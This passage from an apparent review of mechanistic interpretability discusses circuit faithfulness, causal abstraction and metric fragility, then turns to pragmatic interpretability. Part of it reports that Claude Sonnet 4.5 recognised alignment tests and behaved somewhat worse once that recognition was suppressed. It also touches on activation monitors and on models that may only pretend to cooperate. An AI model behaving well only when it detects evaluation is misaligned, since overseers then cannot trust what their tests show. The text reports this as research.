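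GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that move information from some words in the text to others. Wang and colleagues measured the model's performance by the logit difference, its raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

To find the heads responsible, they used a form of activation patching, in which researchers run a model on one sentence but replace a component's activation with its value on another sentence, here one with three unrelated names. If the logit difference falls sharply, the component was carrying information the task needs. Their version, path patching, replaces the activation only along direct routes to a chosen destination. This let them trace the computation backwards from the output, one group of heads at a time.

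The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and three of the classes do most of the work:

1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before and record where.
2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the next group's attention away from both occurrences of "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

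Wang and colleagues checked these roles separately. For example, they calculated what each name-mover head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They then tested the whole circuit by ablating, or disabling, everything outside it. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on its average value, so they replaced each output with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This keeps the grammatical information but removes information about which name occurs twice.

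Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only circuit *C* is intact, and F(M) the average for the full model. Circuit faithfulness depends on the gap

|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Matching the model's average performance is a much narrower property than faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. A circuit could score too high on some sentences and too low on others and still match the average perfectly.

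Faithfulness can also miss a backup mechanism. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They therefore added a test of completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to further damage. For every set *K* of parts of the circuit,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where C∖K means the circuit without *K*. There are far too many sets to test them all. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search that built up *K* step by step to make the gap as large as possible found sets with gaps of up to 3.09. That is 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit fails this test badly.

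Minimality requires every part to matter. For each part *v*, there should be some set *K* for which removing *v* as well makes a large difference:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

Every head passed a low bar, changing the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

Faithfulness alone would have favoured a simpler but poorer circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer. Its gap in faithfulness was only 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46. Yet tests on random sets and whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

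The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" should make it answer wrongly more often. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the heads behave on the altered sentences. The explanation also leaves out the layers between the attention layers, even though the model cannot do the task when all but the first of them are disabled.

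The circuit is now mainly a test case for other methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task to study a model's mistakes, partly because researchers can compare new findings with the published circuit. The circuit is less useful for testing AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent may have memorised it and could "rediscover" it without analysing the network. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which GPT-5 describes the main classes of attention head and lists individual heads, although it wrongly attributes the work to Anthropic.

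### Testing an algorithm by swapping its intermediate results

Wang and colleagues' scores measure how much of a network's performance remains when parts of it are missing. Causal abstraction tests more specifically whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*.

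They begin with a hypothesis, such as that the network first computes *x* + *y* and then adds *z*. Next they propose a location in the network that stores the intermediate sum. They test the proposal with an interchange intervention, which swaps an intermediate result from one input into the computation for another:

1. On the input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm computes 1 + 2 = 3 and outputs 6.
2. On the input (4, 5, 6), its intermediate sum is 9.
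3. Putting that 9 into the first computation should give 9 + 3 = 12.
4. The researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at the proposed location with those from (4, 5, 6).
5. If the network also outputs 12, it has passed this test.

If the location stored only *x*, the swap would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 and the hypothesis would fail. If the network's outputs match the algorithm's for every pair of inputs, and also for swaps of *z*, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Finding the sum in the activations with a separate classifier would be weaker evidence, because a network can contain information it never uses.

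Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge how two sentences are logically related. A network based on the language model BERT was right 88% of the time on a hard test, and swaps showed that it partly followed a tree-shaped logical algorithm. They found no such structure in a weaker network, which was right 46% of the time.

Few trained networks will match a simple algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy:

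accuracy = swaps where network and algorithm agree ÷ all swaps tested

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) treats 100% as perfect abstraction and anything lower as approximate. It extends the method to variables spread over many neurons by rotating the activations before each swap. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

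This is the kind of graded measure that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted for faithfulness, and it can distinguish networks that give identical answers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small logic network with four possible inputs and two intermediate variables. Swapping each variable across the 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 swaps. The network answers all four inputs correctly but disagrees with the algorithm on six swaps, so it scores 26/32, or 81.25%. Further training raises the score to 100% without changing the network's answers to the four inputs. The score still depends on the algorithm, locations and inputs that the researchers chose.

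### Matching outputs and matching steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a definition of the whole field. In their view, a mechanistic explanation must have four properties:

- **Model-level:** it explains the network itself, and not a larger system of prompts and tools built around it. Reading a chain of thought therefore falls outside the field.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions.
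- **Causal-mechanistic:** it traces an unbroken chain of causes, whereas a correlation such as that between shark attacks and ice-cream sales does not.
- **Falsifiable:** evidence could show it to be wrong.

Lipton asked for this kind of definition, and it is strict enough to exclude some of the field's own work. The indirect-object circuit, for example, leaves gaps in the causal chain. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that requiring an explanation of the complete path from input to output would rule out most early mechanistic research.

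Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model, and they class Wang and colleagues' measure as behavioural. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the intermediate states it predicts at each layer match the model's activations. Before the extra training, the logic network produced the same outputs as its algorithm, so behavioural faithfulness was perfect, but its internal steps did not fully match the algorithm's.

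Explanatory faithfulness gives a clearer meaning to the "true reasoning process" that Jacovi and Goldberg left open, defining it as the network's own computation, described in terms of the structures it has learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that such structures must exist, because a network's success on new data would otherwise be a miracle. That success is a good reason to think that the network has captured real patterns, but a weaker reason to think that its computation has a single best description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't say how closely an explanation must match the computation, and they accept that the right level of precision depends on what someone wants to do with the explanation, so Lipton's question about purpose remains part of the definition.

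Sharkey and colleagues define understanding how a network makes decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. By this standard, predicting the effect of repeating "Mary" is a modest success. The failed completeness test counts against the circuit, which wrongly predicts what the model will do when certain heads are missing.

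Even an explanation that matches the network perfectly at every layer might not help people if its steps involve concepts they cannot grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "explanatory optimism" for the assumption that people can understand most of what matters in a network. They do not argue for this assumption, and they say that convincing evidence against it should lead mechanistic researchers to reconsider their direction.

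## The doubters: the definition is still missing, or is not needed

Some researchers doubt that mechanistic work has resolved Lipton's complaint, because the field's central terms and tests still allow incompatible answers. Others care less about resolving the complaint and would rather judge interpretability by what people can do with it.

### Words with several meanings

Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses of the word "mechanistic".

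| Use | What counts as mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals, such as its weights or activations |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the community that grew up around the term |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research in AI, especially on language models |

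The community in the third row formed largely outside academic language research. Many of its members joined because they worried about AI risk, and until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs and forums. When the label refers to this community, it describes who did the research rather than how they did it. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, classed activation patching as mechanistic, but he did not class the paper he credited with the technique that way. The field now also uses gradient-based attribution again, which Olah wanted the term to exclude.

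The meaning of "feature" is just as unsettled. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction in a network's activations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) treat it as a variable in the algorithm that explains the network, and researchers then match that variable to neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe three rival hypotheses: networks store such information in individual neurons, in linear directions, or in some arbitrary non-linear form. If a sparse autoencoder fails to find a feature, the network may lack it or may store it non-linearly.

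Loose labels do limited damage because exact claims, such as Wang and colleagues' about attention heads, don't depend on what the field is called. It would be more serious if exact claims could pass the field's own tests and still contradict one another.

### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues looked for such contradictions in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example computes exclusive or (XOR), which takes two inputs, A and B, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to do this. One algorithm checks that A or B is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another looks for A without B, or B without A. The outputs are identical, but the intermediate values differ:

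| A | B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched for explanations in two ways. The first search started with circuits. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, in every way consistent with the activations, which gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. The second search started with two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for neurons that held each algorithm's intermediate values. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to neurons with a perfect score, including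 some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases that could rule out a wrong explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Richer tasks may therefore leave fewer explanations to choose from. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

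Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that a single extra node is a good reason to dismiss a quite different explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend matching a network's internal steps as well as its outputs. That rules out many bad explanations, but both searches already checked internal steps in some form and still left thousands of candidates.

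*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task in a language model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that such circuits all do the same thing. If so, having several matters less, because researchers disagree only about where the computation happens. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of chosen groups of neurons in three families of language model. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. A researcher who finds one good circuit therefore still has to look for others and check whether they implement the same algorithm.

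### Mappings that can fit anything

Causal abstraction has a further problem, because researchers must choose how to match a network's activations to an algorithm's variables. They transform a layer's activations *h* with a map φ, swap part of the result for the same part from another input, and reverse the transformation:

h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h)))

In most studies φ is a rotation or another linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ isn't restricted in this way, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all information about the input and can lead to any output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

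This is roughly because a flexible enough φ can work like a lookup table if every input produces different activations. It can identify the input, supply the algorithm's intermediate value, and pick new activations that make the rest of the network produce the required answer. Researchers would then credit the network with a computation that φ had done.

The experiments suggest this can happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, and a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task that first records the order of the names. With a non-linear φ, even models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. In the 410-million-parameter model, a complex φ gave almost perfect scores at every stage of training, even though the model didn't begin to learn the task until around step 3,000. Linear maps gave nearly perfect scores only when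 the model was fully trained.

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data. In a separate test on small networks, one of three algorithms stayed near 50% with every kind of map, apparently because even the non-linear map had too little capacity.

The natural reply is to restrict φ to linear maps, and the results on random models support it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that researchers then knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks can. But the restriction is an assumption about how networks store information, and it doesn't remove every false match. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable researchers are looking for. *Validating Causal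 Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes further safeguards, such as intervening on several variables at once, but acknowledges that they only reduce the problem.

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe an earlier version of this dispute. Language researchers once trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect grammatical information in a network's activations. Many probes seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers responded by adding baselines and limiting the probes' complexity, but Sutter and colleagues say the researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

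### Scores that depend on the test

Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect-object circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's performance. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that this figure depends heavily on how researchers disable the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole attention heads with averages. When Miller and colleagues instead cut the individual connections outside the circuit, which is closer to the circuit Wang and colleagues described, the median score was well over 100%. Replacing activations with values from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one.

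Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging before dividing gives

(3 + 2) ÷ (4 + 1) = 100%

but averaging the two percentages gives

(75% + 200%) ÷ 2 = 137.5%

The circuit is far off on one of these sentences, but the first calculation doesn't show this. Miller and colleagues found this kind of variation in the real circuit, where a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent.

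Some of the disagreement arises because different methods test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, so the circuit can leave it out. Similarly, in GPT-2, setting components to zero tests for whatever makes the model produce a name at all, whereas replacing them with their averages tests only how it chooses between names. Miller and colleagues conclude that there is no best circuit for a set of prompts until someone specifies the test.

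Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to judge faithfulness by degree doesn't solve this, because measuring degree requires a fixed scale. Later studies are more careful but haven't settled on a scale. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with a second ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses one method for all its comparisons but also reports results under another. Under that other method, two of its circuits, in models from Google and Meta, scored 0.00, while a similar circuit in a third model still scored 0.92.

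Common scores for sparse autoencoders have a related weakness. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the logic of Adebayo's randomization tests to these scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then wrote a description of each feature and used it to judge which highlighted words had really activated the feature. In many settings, trained and random models scored similarly, particularly the larger models. The scores did fall to near chance when the researchers gave each word fresh random values every time it appeared, so the test could detect that change.

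Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve patterns already present in text, which an autoencoder could describe correctly. In trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. The problem is therefore mainly with the scores, because an autoencoder can find features that are easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing.

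### Usefulness instead of a definition

Much like Lipton, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretability" and related terms lack a precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Unlike Lipton, Krishnan concludes that treating interpretability as the goal mistakes one possible solution for the problem, because people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. For example, an auditor can check for discrimination by comparing a risk score's errors across racial groups, without knowing how the model works.

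This is convincing where people can learn what they need from a model's outputs, but they learn less from outputs when the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda discusses work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, which made its good behaviour weak evidence. Researchers suppressed internal representations linked to that recognition, and the model behaved somewhat worse. Ordinary testing could not have shown this, and the researchers found it without first mapping the model's circuits.

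In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe their Google DeepMind team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems that matter for developing artificial general intelligence safely and that suit its skills. It uses proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems on current models, to measure progress.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully through their components. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful for catching problems. Another is the need to investigate misbehaviour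 that has already occurred, including cyberattacks on real systems.

Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text are more tractable. Anthropic's production monitors build on such tools, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Lipton's worry about text explanations also applies to these translations.

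A tool can also be useful and still mislead people about how a model works. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can change the output as predicted but for the wrong reason, by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use. According to Méloux and colleagues, defenders of the method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. That is enough for someone who only wants to steer the model's output, but not for someone who wants to know why the model misbehaved when nobody was intervening. The same question applies to the Sonnet experiment, because the suppressed representations might have affected more than the model's suspicion of tests.

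### The case for full understanding, and a doubt about it

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that knowledge of a model's mechanisms can distinguish between hypotheses that behaviour alone cannot, such as whether the model is cooperative or only pretending to be, and that such knowledge is more likely to remain useful for future models. Gao also points to steady progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits.

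Some of that progress comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which Gao co-wrote. The researchers trained language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had few connections. The resulting circuits were considerably more faithful than earlier ones at the same level of detail. They still fell short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap should make no difference. The method also requires specially trained models, so it does not directly explain the models people already use.

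In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain why the hope of reading an ordinary model like a computer program could fail even if researchers identified every feature correctly. Because the features share a limited space, a large weight may connect two features that never occur together and have no useful connection. Anyone who read the weights directly would mistake this connection for a real mechanism.

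Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They regard large networks as complex systems whose behaviour is too intricate to compress into an account a person could grasp. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons instead of single neurons and circuits. They still want to look inside models, so their position differs from Krishnan's. The gaps in the indirect-object circuit are consistent with their doubt but don't prove it, because better methods or sparser models might make the parts easier to understand.

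### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about whether a network has one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to refer to structures that exist in the network, which makes thousands of conflicting accounts a serious problem. Méloux and colleagues leave room for the view that more than one explanation can be acceptable. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The comparison works only for explanations that make the same predictions for every possible test. Two circuits that match on ordinary sentences may still give different predictions for what happens when an attention head is removed.

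They also disagree about whether people must be able to follow the explanation. Lipton's simulatability requires it, and Gao's programme aims for it. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it isn't achievable at the level of individual parts. For a pragmatic researcher, it depends on the task. An automatic monitor may catch misbehaviour from activations that nobody can read, but an investigation into an incident's causes has to produce an explanation people can understand.

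The remaining disagreement is about purpose, which Lipton asked for alongside a definition. Krishnan and the pragmatic researchers start from a purpose and judge a method by whether it serves it. Miller and colleagues' results suggest that even a technical definition needs one, because the right circuit depends on the researcher's question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the pragmatic and ambitious programmes among six orientations in a field whose scope and standards are still evolving. The ambitious researchers have a reason to resist tying the definition too closely to a purpose, because a full account of a network could reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for with a proxy task.
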